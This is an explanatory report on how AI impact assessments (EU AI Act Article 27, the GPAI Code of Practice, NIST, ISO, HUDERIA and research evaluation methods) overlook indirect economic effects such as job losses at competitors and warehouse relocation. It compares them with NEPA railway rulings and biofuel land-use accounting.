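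In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public, with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to those sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. The programmers who switched to ChatGPT presumably found it useful, but anyone who still relies on public answers now has fewer new ones to read.

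Data centres compete with households for electricity. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 American states and Washington, DC, holds auctions to ensure that enough power stations will be available. Its independent market monitor calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had raised the cost of the auction for 2025/26 by $9.3 billion, to $14.7 billion. Not all of these data centres run AI. The closure of old power stations and changes to the auction rules also raised the price.

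More demand can also make electricity cheaper. Suppose a network costs $100 million a year and delivers 100 million units, or $1 a unit. If a data centre buys another 25 million units and the existing lines can carry them, the network cost falls to 80 cents a unit. If the network's owner must spend another $50 million a year on new lines, it rises to $1.20. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that, over the preceding years, American states with faster growth in demand had tended to have smaller price increases. The effect on a household depends on how much spare capacity its grid has and on how regulators divide the cost of new equipment.

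### Freight brokers

The closest parallel to the container would be AI that makes freight cheaper to arrange. Brokers match loads with trucks, and much of their work is quoting prices, taking orders and booking appointments. C.H. Robinson, a large American broker, said in 2025 that its AI agents had performed more than three million such tasks.

That figure measures the broker's own work, not whether cheaper freight has exposed local manufacturers to distant competitors, as the container did. Freight rates alone would not reveal this, because American trucking rates had already fallen sharply after 2022 as demand weakened. An economist could instead compare products or towns where AI cut the cost of arranging a shipment by different amounts, as Donaldson and Hornbeck compared places where railways changed market access by different amounts.

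### Which effects people predicted

| Effect | Path | What people predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer call centre jobs worldwide | Substitution, possibly with relocation to the Philippines | Frey and Osborne rated telemarketing as almost certain to be automatable in 2013 |
| Fewer freelance contracts in developing countries | Substitution | General warnings about automation, but also forecasts of growing service exports |
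| Less value in a tailored job application | Loss of a signal | Economic theory implied it, but studies of AI's role came mainly after ChatGPT |
| More reports for software maintainers | Congestion | Stenberg described the problem in January 2024, after such reports had reached him |
| Fewer visits to websites and fewer public answers | Substitution, then pressure on a shared resource | Publishers warned about lost visits in 2023, when Google was testing AI summaries |
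| Higher costs on some electricity grids | Pressure on a shared resource | Grid operators forecast the demand because they have to buy capacity in advance |

Call centres were an obvious candidate for automation. L.E.K. Consulting cited Frey and Osborne's work in a paper on the industry years before ChatGPT. In 2022 the research company Gartner predicted that conversational AI would save $80 billion in call centre labour costs in 2026. The Philippine industry, which was closer to the work, was more optimistic about jobs, and its forecast of 2.5 million also dates from 2022. But in January 2026, according to titles listed in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), Gartner predicted that by 2030 AI would cost more per resolved problem than an offshore agent. If this forecast is right, some clients may return to human agents.

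Later warnings were mostly conditional. ITIF's *How Generative AI Is Changing the Global South’s IT Services Sector* (2024) said language models might disrupt service exports from poorer countries, but by then Betai and Chen's data already covered more than a year of falling contracts. Cucio and Hennig (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, estimated that about a third of Philippine workers were highly exposed to AI and that AI could make about 60% of those workers more productive. The rest of the highly exposed group, roughly 13% of all workers, had less prospect of a benefit. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* suggested in 2026 that AI might reverse offshoring, depending on how the technology develops.

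A list of the tasks AI can perform would have pointed to call centre agents and freelance writers but missed the job applicant who writes her own letters, just as a similar list for the container would have missed the garment worker. Michael Spence's 1973 model of job market signals explained why employers trust evidence that takes effort to produce, and in 2019 Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik analysed how gaming can make such evidence less informative. Someone who knew this work and saw a program write a convincing letter in 2022 could have predicted that employers would stop trusting letters, but would have found it harder to predict that they would turn to reputation scores, which newcomers don't have.

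## What AI impact assessments ask, and what assessors find with them

Unlike a list of tasks, an impact assessment usually requires its writer to name the people a system will affect. Whether those people include someone like the garment worker depends on who must write the assessment, which effects count and how far ahead the writer has to look.

### Fundamental rights assessments in the European Union

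The European Union's AI Act (2024) created one of the best-known legal duties of this kind. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 27*, some organisations must assess how a "high-risk" AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits. The organisation using the system, which lawyers call the deployer, must describe:

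- (a) the process in which it will use the system;
- (b) how long and how often it will use the system;
- (c) the categories of people and groups likely to be affected in that setting;
- (d) the specific risks of harm to them;
- (e) how people will oversee the system;
- (f) what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

No deployer has had to complete one yet. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. It now starts on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Commission published a draft questionnaire in November 2026 that follows the same six points, and the public can comment on it until 15 January 2027.

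Point (c) covers people "likely to be affected" by the system's use, whether or not the system makes decisions about them, so a generous reading could include a distant competitor's employees. But the harm must concern a fundamental right. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects people's freedom to work and to run a business, but it doesn't normally protect them from losing customers to a cheaper competitor. Point (b) concerns how long the deployer will use the system, not how long its effects will take to appear.

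The duty also applies to few private companies. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It excludes high-risk systems that help run critical infrastructure such as road traffic and electricity supply. Deployers don't have to consult outsiders. According to an explanatory passage in the EU AI Act, they "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

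Guidance for assessors mostly concerns decisions about individuals. *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), gives public benefits and asylum as examples of areas where AI can profoundly affect people's rights. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the civil society group ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is mainly for public authorities. In both, the typical affected person is someone whose application an official might reject.

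A planned European standard on AI risk management uses wider language. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a draft that covers potential impacts on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large", but only those that result from risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that followed the draft would have to consider a market if an unsafe product disrupted it, but perhaps not if a good product took half the customers in that market. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates.

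### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which thousands of companies may build into their own products, to assess "systemic risks". The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to such models' high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale through the companies that build on the models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

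A large price-mediated effect could arguably meet this definition, since it would have a significant impact on the market. But the definition refers to the EU market, so it would be a poor fit for the Brazilian furniture maker who loses customers to a Polish competitor.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote for the Commission, offers developers a way to show that they comply. A developer that signs it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also list other possible systemic risks and decide which of them its model poses. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples for that list.

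Another example is "economic security", which METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) includes among the risks a developer should review. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, based this template on the Code. A developer could therefore examine whether its model might ruin an industry. Unlike with cyberattacks, it could also conclude that this was not a systemic risk and go no further.

The methods in the Code also suit some risks better than others. Developers are to gather information that does not depend on their own model, including from "market analyses", but the example given is a study of what other AI models on the market can do, not of the markets in which customers will use them. The suggested forecasts cover such things as computing power and energy use.

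At least once a year, developers must also check that their procedures suit the ways they expect people to use their models over the next 12 months. A similar review of the container in 1957 would have looked ahead only to 1958, eight years before the first international service. Developers must estimate when their models will reach more dangerous levels of capability. Those dates may be more than a year away, but the estimates cover the models and not the wider economy.

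### Instruments from Canada, the United States and international bodies

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a compulsory questionnaire for federal departments that automate administrative decisions. Officials answer questions about the system, the decision and the data, and the resulting score places the project on one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more outside review. The questionnaire covers effects on the economic interests of individuals, businesses and communities, and any change the project will make to the number or roles of the department's own staff. Officials must also judge how long effects will last and whether they are reversible.

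The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. Its definition of affected people includes those a system affects indirectly, even if they never interact with it, and its examples of harm include damage to supply chains and the global financial system. This is broad enough to cover the garment worker, but the framework gives companies no procedure for identifying her and does not require them to consider her.

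ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, guides organisations in assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001, lists employment opportunities, trade and commerce among the possible effects on society. HUDERIA, which a committee of the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, is a method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its users rate each possible harm by its scale, scope, probability and reversibility.

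| Instrument | What is assessed | Who counts as affected | Time horizon | Who writes it | Indirect economic effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | One deployer's use of a high-risk system | People and groups likely to be affected in that setting | Period of use | Deployer | Not mentioned |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | A general-purpose model | The public and society in the EU | The model's lifetime, with yearly reviews that look 12 months ahead | Developer | Economic security is an optional example |
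| Canada's questionnaire | An automated government decision | Individuals, businesses and communities | None fixed, but longer-lasting effects score higher | Federal department | Economic interests, as effects of the decision |
| NIST framework | Any AI system | Anyone affected, directly or indirectly | None fixed | Any organisation, voluntarily | Harm to supply chains and the financial system |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any AI system | Individuals, groups and societies | None fixed | Any organisation, voluntarily | Jobs and trade, in the companion standard |
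| HUDERIA | Any AI system | People whose rights are at risk, and democratic institutions | None fixed, with repeated reviews | Governments or companies | No separate category |

The most broadly worded AI impact assessments are voluntary, while the compulsory ones focus on identifiable decisions or a short list of catastrophes. The organisation that wants to build or use the system almost always writes the assessment. It knows its own plans well but has little reason to study the businesses its customers might abandon.

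### What developers publish about their models

Developers also publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) warns, in a short section on economic effects, that the model could automate some jobs and might affect even work that requires years of education. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) has chapters on misuse, the model's alignment, its possible welfare and catastrophic risks, but none on employment or markets. Anthropic studies how people use its models at work in a separate series, the Anthropic Economic Index, but the findings don't have to affect the decision to release a model.

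OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* helps explain why slow economic harm seldom enters that decision. The company counts hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage as severe harm, but it closely tracks only risks that meet several further criteria, including that the harm be either immediate or impossible to remedy. New York's factories closed over decades, and governments could have retrained the workers or supported the city, so a similar loss would probably not meet that criterion.

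### A freight broker completes the form

A hypothetical freight broker illustrates who gets left out of an assessment. The company installs an AI agent that matches loads to trucks, and its managers decide to answer Article 27's questions. The law would normally not require this, because the broker is a private company that provides no public service. That would be true even if the system counted as high-risk because it allocated work according to drivers' past behaviour.

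| Point in Article 27 | The broker's answer |
|---|---|
| (a) Process | The agent reads customers' orders, offers each load to suitable trucks, agrees a price and books the trip |
| (b) Period and frequency | Day and night for two years, then a review |
| (c) People likely to be affected | Drivers and truck owners who want loads, the broker's staff, and customers' shipping clerks |
| (d) Risks of harm | Biased ratings could give some drivers fewer loads, and tight schedules could encourage them to drive when tired |
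| (e) Human oversight | An employee approves unusual prices and can cancel any booking |
| (f) If harm occurs | Drivers can complain and ask a person to review their rating |

These answers are reasonable and could help prevent harm to drivers, but they leave out small brokers who don't have an agent. Those brokers' business depends on knowing which local drivers will be free on a given day. If the agent can find that out for the whole country in seconds, the brokers' customers have less reason to pay them.

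The answers also leave out towns whose businesses depend on waiting truck drivers. Suppose 200 drivers a night stop in one town until they find their next load, and 20 brokers each supply loads to ten of them. If the agent books the next load before a driver arrives, the driver has no reason to stay. When the first broker installs the agent, the town's motels and diners lose ten customers a night, or 5% of the total. If all 20 brokers install one, those businesses lose all 200 customers, yet each broker could honestly report a small effect in its own assessment.

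Companies may no longer have a reason to keep warehouses where they are. Suppose a manufacturer can store goods at a busy road junction or in a remote town where rents are lower. At the junction, storage costs $300 per load and delivery costs $600, a total of $900. In the remote town, storage costs $200 but delivery costs $800, because the truck must drive away empty to find its next load, so the total is $1,000. The agent then finds nearby loads for four out of five of those trucks. If truckers pass on the saving, the average delivery cost from the remote town falls to $640 and the total to $840. The manufacturer moves its goods there, and the junction's warehouse workers lose their jobs to people in a town the broker may never have considered.

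The remote town gains, and the form leaves it out too. The broker could have predicted the fall in delivery costs from its own records. To predict the move, it would also have needed the rents at both sites, which it has no business reason to collect.

A broker who used NIST's definition instead could list all of these people as affected, but she would still have to think of them first and then decide which of hundreds of towns and warehouses to examine more closely.

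### Secondary, tertiary and cascading effects

Several papers from 2026 propose ways to evaluate AI beyond a model's immediate output. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of effect. A primary effect is the output itself, such as a proposed match between a load and a truck. Secondary effects are changes in how people work, for example if dispatchers stop checking the AI's suggestions. Over time, these add up to tertiary effects. The paper's workplace examples of tertiary effects are productivity, profitability and return on investment.

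The method has six stages, beginning with asking people what matters to them and ending with monitoring the system after its introduction. The main example is a school chatbot. Teachers, school leaders and the community worry that people will rely on it too much. Evaluators choose behaviour they can observe that would show over-reliance, such as how carefully teachers review the chatbot's material, and then test it in realistic conditions.

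Schwartz and colleagues also mention changes to society, but in their workplace examples even the tertiary effects stay inside the organisation that uses the AI. For the freight broker, the last effect would be the broker's profit. The evaluation would include the diner owner only if someone invited her or raised her concerns at the first stage.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes that first stage in detail. It suggests consulting people who make decisions about the system, people who will use the findings or be affected by them, and people who could gain or lose from the choice of evaluation criteria. In its example, a publicly owned rail company with 1,000 employees wants an AI tool to rank job applicants. The company's managers ask whether the tool saves time, whether staff are losing skills and whether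 the tool shifts liability to frontline workers.

They also ask who consistently benefits and "who is absorbing new risks". The question doesn't limit whom to consider, so an evaluator could name a recruitment agency that loses its contract or an applicant whose own letter no longer stands out. But Holmes and colleagues group it under fairness and equity, and that label may lead an evaluator to look only at differences between groups of applicants.

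They also have evaluators write down a "linking mechanism", a plausible path from the system's behaviour to an outcome. Their example is a recruiter under time pressure who accepts the applicants at the top of the list. An evaluator could just as easily include a price in such a path: the agent finds return loads, delivery from remote towns becomes cheaper, and manufacturers move their goods. The path might be wrong, but the evaluator would know which rents and freight rates to look up.

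*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascading effects" for interactions between the parts of an AI product, not for effects that spread through an economy. In its example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. One component retrieves his messages about deadlines, another wrongly concludes that he is in crisis, and a third acts on that conclusion. His passing remark leads to a formal report, although a test of any single component might have found nothing wrong.

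This is also a serious problem for a freight agent, because it may combine one company's language model with another's maps and a third's driver ratings. But the cascade that Neumann and Singh describe ends with the product's user, and the warehouse workers would lose their jobs even if every component worked perfectly.

*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) describes a broader audit method, which uses interviews to examine a project's social, environmental and economic impacts as well as its data, its management and its theory of how it will do good. The method is designed mainly for projects that claim to serve the public interest, although auditors can apply it to others. The audit takes place after a system is in use, so auditors can find harm that has already begun, but they do not forecast harm.

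There is little evidence so far on how well any of these methods work. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that most approaches to evaluating AI have not been tested for usability and effectiveness. In their own method, outside experts review a system, and "impacted communities" are among the people to consider. The researchers tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and also interviewed six specialists. The early results were positive, but the trials tested whether reviewers could find problems with the two systems, not whether they could predict effects on, say, landlords or rents.

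### What people list when someone asks them

Researchers have more experience with simply asking people to imagine consequences. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed a sample of 300 statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). The themes included effects on labour, bias, privacy and the environment, so some researchers looked beyond the users of their work.

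The conference replaced the statements with a checklist in 2021, as Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues recount in *AI Ethics Statements* (2022). Researchers may not think about such questions unless they are required to. Kimberly Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists for *"That's important, but..."* (2023) and found that most considered unintended consequences important but rarely had any process for anticipating them.

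Other experiments gave people more help. In *AHA!* (2023), Zana Buçinca and colleagues wrote short stories in which an AI system behaves badly towards a particular kind of person, and asked crowd workers and a language model to complete each one with a possible harm. They collected 4,113 possible harms for five uses of AI. The crowd and the model together produced a more varied list than either did alone, and nine professionals who tried the method said it suggested people and harms they would have missed.

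The method helps most with harms that begin with a fault. A story about the freight agent might start when it wrongly rates a driver as unreliable, and a crowd worker could easily continue from there. A story about the diner owner is harder to start, because she loses her customers when the agent does its job well. The total of 4,113 also includes harms to many kinds of people, so it doesn't show how often anyone thought of a person outside the system's reach.

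Zijie Wang and colleagues built a similar aid into the software people use to develop AI applications. In *Farsight* (2024), they tested it with 42 people building such applications. Participants became better at identifying harms on their own afterwards, and their comments suggested that the aid had encouraged them to think beyond immediate harms.

People who write a whole scenario have to explain how one event leads to another, which is closer to what the machinist's case required. For *Anticipating Impacts* (2024), Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger asked 119 people to write scenarios about generative AI and the news. They were news consumers, content creators and technology developers, so the group included people who might be affected by a technology they had not chosen.

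In a follow-up, *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), Julia Barnett, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos had GPT-4 write pairs of scenarios, one with and one without an EU rule that requires companies to disclose AI-generated content. They asked 234 people to rate the scenarios for severity, plausibility and other qualities. Participants thought the rule would reduce harm to workers and to people's well-being but do little for social cohesion or security.

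These experiments measured whether the answers were varied, useful or plausible, not whether the harms later occurred. Plausibility is a risky test for indirect effects. Raymond Vernon's team discarded results about New York that seemed too improbable, and a panel of shipping experts in 1956 might well have given a low rating to a scenario in which imports of Malaysian blouses closed Manhattan workshops. A long list may include the harm that later occurs, but an assessor with 4,113 possible harms still has to choose which few to investigate.

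### How much research looks beyond the application

An assessor could also start from published research. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviews 1,291 studies published from 2010 to the end of 2024, with a few more recent additions, and sorts them by the level at which the effects arise. Computing-related effects come from building and running AI, application-level effects are the immediate results of a particular use, and systemic effects follow from wider changes in behaviour or institutions.

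| | Environmental studies (523) | Well-being studies (768) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing-related | About 31% | 1% |
| Application-level | 58% | 55% |
| Systemic | 11% | 44% |

The same system can look good at one level of assessment and bad at another. Suppose a truck drives 100 kilometres a day, 20 of them empty. The freight agent cuts the empty distance to 10, so an application-level study finds that the truck drives 10% less. But cheaper freight may lead shops to order from suppliers further away. If the loaded distance rises from 80 kilometres to 95, the truck drives 105 kilometres a day, and only a study of the wider system would find the increase.

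Among environmental studies, 92% of those at the application level described AI's effects as mainly positive, compared with 53% at the systemic level. Luna Carmeno and colleagues attribute the optimism of the environmental research, 82% of which is positive overall, to its large number of application-level studies. That seems to explain only part of it, because about 75% would still be positive if environmental research had the same mix of levels as well-being research and the results at each level stayed the same. These percentages count researchers' conclusions, which may be wrong.

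Many studies of effects on people look beyond the application (44% of 768, or almost 340). But 54% of the well-being studies are conceptual, meaning they offer arguments or frameworks instead of new observations, and only 28% are quantitative. Few use methods that involve the affected people. The freight broker could therefore find plenty of reasons to worry about inequality or the concentration of power, but would have much more trouble finding a figure for how many warehouse jobs move when the cost of an empty trip falls.

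## How other fields have assessed indirect effects

Like the freight broker, officials who approve railways, set fuel standards and draw up regional plans have had to consider plausible effects on distant people without a figure for them. Regulators of online platforms now face the same problem. These fields have adopted very different rules about how far an assessor must trace effects.

### An oil railway in Utah

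Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required US federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they take or approve an action that could significantly affect the environment. The agency must consider the statement, but it can still approve a harmful project.

Officials soon read the law as covering more than the construction site. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that advises agencies on NEPA, issued regulations that it kept for decades. They defined indirect effects as those "later in time or farther removed in distance" but still reasonably foreseeable (Council on Environmental Quality, *Terminology and Index*, 2010). These included growth that a project might cause, such as new houses on farmland near a motorway exit. *Growth-Induced Land Development Caused by Highway and Other Projects* (Mandelker, 2013) notes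 that several reports recommended a quick screening test for such growth, but that courts paid limited attention to whether an effect met the tests of causation and foreseeability.

These regulations would have done little to help the machinist, because economic or social effects alone did not require a statement. An agency had to discuss such effects only if it was already writing a statement and they were connected to physical changes to the environment.

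In one early case, the duty produced an accurate forecast. In the 1970s the Interstate Commerce Commission considered a 150-mile railway to coal mines in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. *Environmental Respondents' Brief* (Glitzenstein, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 1974 impact statement called mining "a major secondary impact" of the railway and forecast a large increase in coal shipments from the basin. By 2008 Wyoming was producing more than 400 million tons a year, most of it from that basin. The statement was less definite about effects at the coal's destinations, because coal had many uses.

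Almost 50 years later, the Commission's successor, the Surface Transportation Board, considered an 88-mile railway that would let oil companies send waxy crude oil from Utah's Uinta Basin to Gulf Coast refineries. The Board's impact statement and supporting documents ran to more than 3,600 pages. They estimated how many wells the railway would lead to and covered some effects of drilling and refining, as *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* recounts. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the Board should have examined those effects more fully, including harm to wildlife in the basin and to people living near the refineries.

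Glitzenstein and colleagues, who represented environmental groups in the case, argued that the Board already had the information it needed. It had counted the extra oil production when it estimated the railway's economic benefits, and it had identified the likely refineries to predict where the trains would go.

In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. All eight justices who took part sided with the Board, and five of them joined a broad opinion. As Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, the Court said judges should accept an agency's choice about how far to look for effects if the choice is reasonable. It also said an agency need not assess separate projects that other people would carry out and that it has no power to regulate, even if it can foresee them. The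 Court added that NEPA had made railways, housing and wind turbines slower and more expensive to build.

The other three justices gave a narrower reason. A railway must carry any customer's lawful freight, so in their view the Board could not have rejected the line because of the oil. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), they would have decided the case solely on the ground that the Board did not have to make a finding that could not lawfully change its decision.

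This ruling allows an effect to be excluded if it depends on a separate project that somebody else decides to undertake, but not because of distance alone. Pollution that flows many miles down a river can still count. Effects that work through prices nearly always depend on other people's decisions. The machinist lost her job after a department store chose a Malaysian supplier, and a court that applied the same reasoning to her case could exclude the job loss because it depended on the store's choice.

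Critics reply that courts do not usually reason this way. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) points out that a landlord who refuses to repair a tenant's lock may be liable for a burglary, even though the burglar made his own decision. Congress also added the words "reasonably foreseeable" to NEPA in 2023. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta* objects that the Court cited no evidence about NEPA's costs and overlooked its main benefit, which is that agencies often reduce a harm once they have to look for it. Kranz and Perls doubt the Court's assurance that other agencies will review the separate projects, because more of those projects may become exempt.

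The critics seem right that the extra drilling was foreseeable, since it was the purpose of the railway. It is harder to say how much of that drilling the railway would cause. In December 2025 Progressive Railroading's *Dual Class I-served oil terminal to double capacity by late 2026* reported that an existing rail terminal for the basin's oil would expand from 70,000 to 140,000 barrels a day. Some of the drilling could therefore go ahead without the new line, and a fair assessment would have to subtract it from the railway's effects.

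Agencies have won most cases since the *Seven County* ruling. *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a review by the law firm WilmerHale, found that agencies prevailed in more than 80% of 44 decisions that applied the ruling. Some judges accepted limits that the agency had never explained. *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, put agencies' success rate in federal appeals courts at 92% after the ruling, against 71% for 2025 as a whole. The cases were few and involved different projects, so the ruling may not explain the whole difference. The Council on Environmental Quality also withdrew its regulations in 2025, leaving each agency to define the effects it will consider.

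### Ethanol and farmland elsewhere

Biofuel researchers have followed an effect through the kind of decisions that the Supreme Court allowed agencies to leave out. Earlier studies had found that corn ethanol caused about 20% less greenhouse gas than petrol, because growing corn takes carbon dioxide out of the air. But when American farmers sell corn to ethanol plants instead of cattle farms, the price of corn rises, and farmers in other countries clear forest or grassland to grow the missing feed.

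*Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases* (Searchinger et al., 2008) estimated this indirect land-use change by using a model of world agriculture to simulate an extra 56 billion litres of American corn ethanol a year. In the simulation, the ethanol used the corn from 12.8 million hectares. Some of that corn did not need replacing, because ethanol plants also produce animal feed and because higher prices led people to eat slightly less meat and dairy. But yields were lower abroad, so farmers still brought 10.8 million hectares of new land into use.

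Each new hectare released an average of 351 tons of greenhouse gas, measured as carbon dioxide, or about 3.8 billion tons in all. Spread over 30 years of ethanol production, that is a little over 100 grams for each megajoule of energy in the fuel. The published figure is 104:

| Fuel | Greenhouse gas per megajoule |
|---|---|
| Petrol | 92 grams |
| Corn ethanol, without land-use change | 74 grams |
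| Corn ethanol, with land-use change | 177 grams |

Once the land is cleared, ethanol saves about 18 grams of emissions per megajoule each year, so it would take 167 years to offset the emissions from clearing. Under much more favourable assumptions about yields, land and technology, it would still take 34 years. The figure of 104 grams per megajoule for clearing comes from spreading those emissions over 30 years, which is a policy judgement. Spreading them over 100 years would reduce it to about 31 grams.

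Searchinger also explained why a rule against growing fuel crops on newly cleared land would achieve little. Ethanol plants would buy corn from existing fields, and someone else would clear land to replace the food those fields had supplied. An inspector who visited every farm supplying an ethanol plant might find no deforestation.

California was the first government to charge fuel suppliers for this effect. Under its Low Carbon Fuel Standard, which the state's Air Resources Board adopted in 2009, each fuel has a score:

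score = emissions from making and using the fuel + emissions from indirect land-use change

Suppliers earn credits for fuels that score below a yearly limit and must obtain credits for fuels that score above it. The Board used a general-equilibrium model to calculate the indirect part of a fuel's score. For corn ethanol, the model's results ranged from about 18 to 44 grams per megajoule, and the Board adopted the average, 30.

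This was far below Searchinger's 104, mainly because the model projected that farmers would clear less land. In a 2010 study with the same type of model, Thomas Hertel and colleagues estimated that farmers would bring only about 28 new hectares into use for every 100 hectares of corn grown for ethanol, compared with 84 in Searchinger's estimate. Hertel's team assumed that higher prices would lead farmers to get more from their existing fields, whereas Searchinger had assumed that gains and losses in yield would cancel out.

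In 2015 the Air Resources Board reduced the figure for corn ethanol again, to 19.8 grams. The revised model included land that farmers already switched between crops and pasture, which usually releases less carbon than forest when ploughed. The Board also used new estimates of yields on newly farmed land, how by-products replace animal feed, and the carbon in different kinds of soil and vegetation. The reduction of about a third came from these changes to the model and its data, not from observations of less deforestation.

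A 10-gram change in the figure for land-use change can decide whether a fuel is worth selling. Suppose the limit is 85 grams and an ethanol plant's other emissions are 60. If land-use change counts for 30 grams, the total is 90 grams and a supplier of a million litres must obtain credits for about 105 tons, whereas at 20 grams the supplier earns credits for about the same amount.

Nobody can directly measure the emissions that biofuels cause through indirect land-use change, because satellites can show that a farmer in Brazil cleared a forest but not that he did so because of ethanol in Iowa. In 2010, Richard Plevin and colleagues estimated that these emissions could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 142 grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule of corn ethanol. In 2022, Tyler Lark and colleagues used US land-use records to estimate the effects of the federal biofuel mandate. They attributed 2.1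 million hectares of additional American cropland to it and concluded that corn ethanol's emissions were probably at least 24% higher than petrol's. Other researchers disputed their result.

Lower figures can also hide a different harm. If a model predicts that people will eat less when prices rise, it also predicts that farmers will clear less land, which improves the fuel's score. Searchinger's 2008 estimate included some of this effect too, and about half of the reduction in meat and dairy came from poorer diets in developing countries. A climate assessor would record that reduction as a saving, even though it meant that some people could no longer afford the food.

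The EU considered adding emissions from indirect land-use change to each fuel's total but decided against it. In 2015 it published estimates of these emissions, which were 12 grams per megajoule for cereals, 13 for sugar crops and 55 for oil crops. Suppliers had to report emissions using these figures, but the figures did not affect whether a fuel counted towards the EU's renewable energy targets. The EU instead limited how much fuel from food and feed crops could count, generally to 7% of the energy used in transport.

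A 2019 regulation then singled out the riskiest crops. A crop is high-risk if the area used to grow it has been expanding fast enough worldwide and more than 10% of that expansion has been on land that stores a lot of carbon, such as forest and peatland. The European Commission put that share at 45% for palm oil and 8% for soy, so it classed palm oil as high-risk but not soy. Countries must stop counting high-risk fuels by 2030, unless the producer can show that the crop came from extra yields or unused land.

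This rule depends on observed changes in land use, so regulators do not have to agree on a model. But it treats 8% as no risk and 11% as high risk. It can also move the problem elsewhere. If fuel companies replace palm oil with European rapeseed oil, food companies may buy palm oil to replace the rapeseed oil. Indonesia and Malaysia, the largest producers of palm oil, challenged the policy at the World Trade Organization. In 2024 and 2025, WTO panels accepted that the EU could regulate indirect land-use change in principle, but found faults in how the EU had designed and applied the rules.

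### Assessing a whole plan or region

Some harms are too small to notice in any one project. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under NEPA*, a handbook for federal agencies, attributes much of the continuing environmental damage to these small harms adding up. Suppose the fish in a river die if farms take more than 10% of its summer water, and each farm takes 1%. An assessor who studies any one farm on its own will find no harm, but eleven farms together will kill the fish.

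A cumulative assessment adds a project's effects to those of past, present and expected future projects. A strategic assessment begins earlier, with a plan for a whole region or industry, so the planner can decide how many farms to allow and where. Under NEPA, agencies could write one broad statement for a plan and then shorter ones for the projects within it, a practice called tiering. A 2001 EU directive requires authorities to assess many public plans before adopting them, and to consider alternatives as well as secondary, cumulative and long-term effects.

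This kind of assessment is limited because somebody must have a plan to assess. In the 1970s environmental groups asked for a single assessment of coal mining across the Northern Great Plains. The Supreme Court refused to require one in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), because no agency had proposed a plan for the whole region, though it said that an agency should consider related projects together if they were awaiting approval at the same time. By this reasoning nobody would have had to assess the container as a whole, because shipping lines, ports and shops in many countries made their decisions separately.

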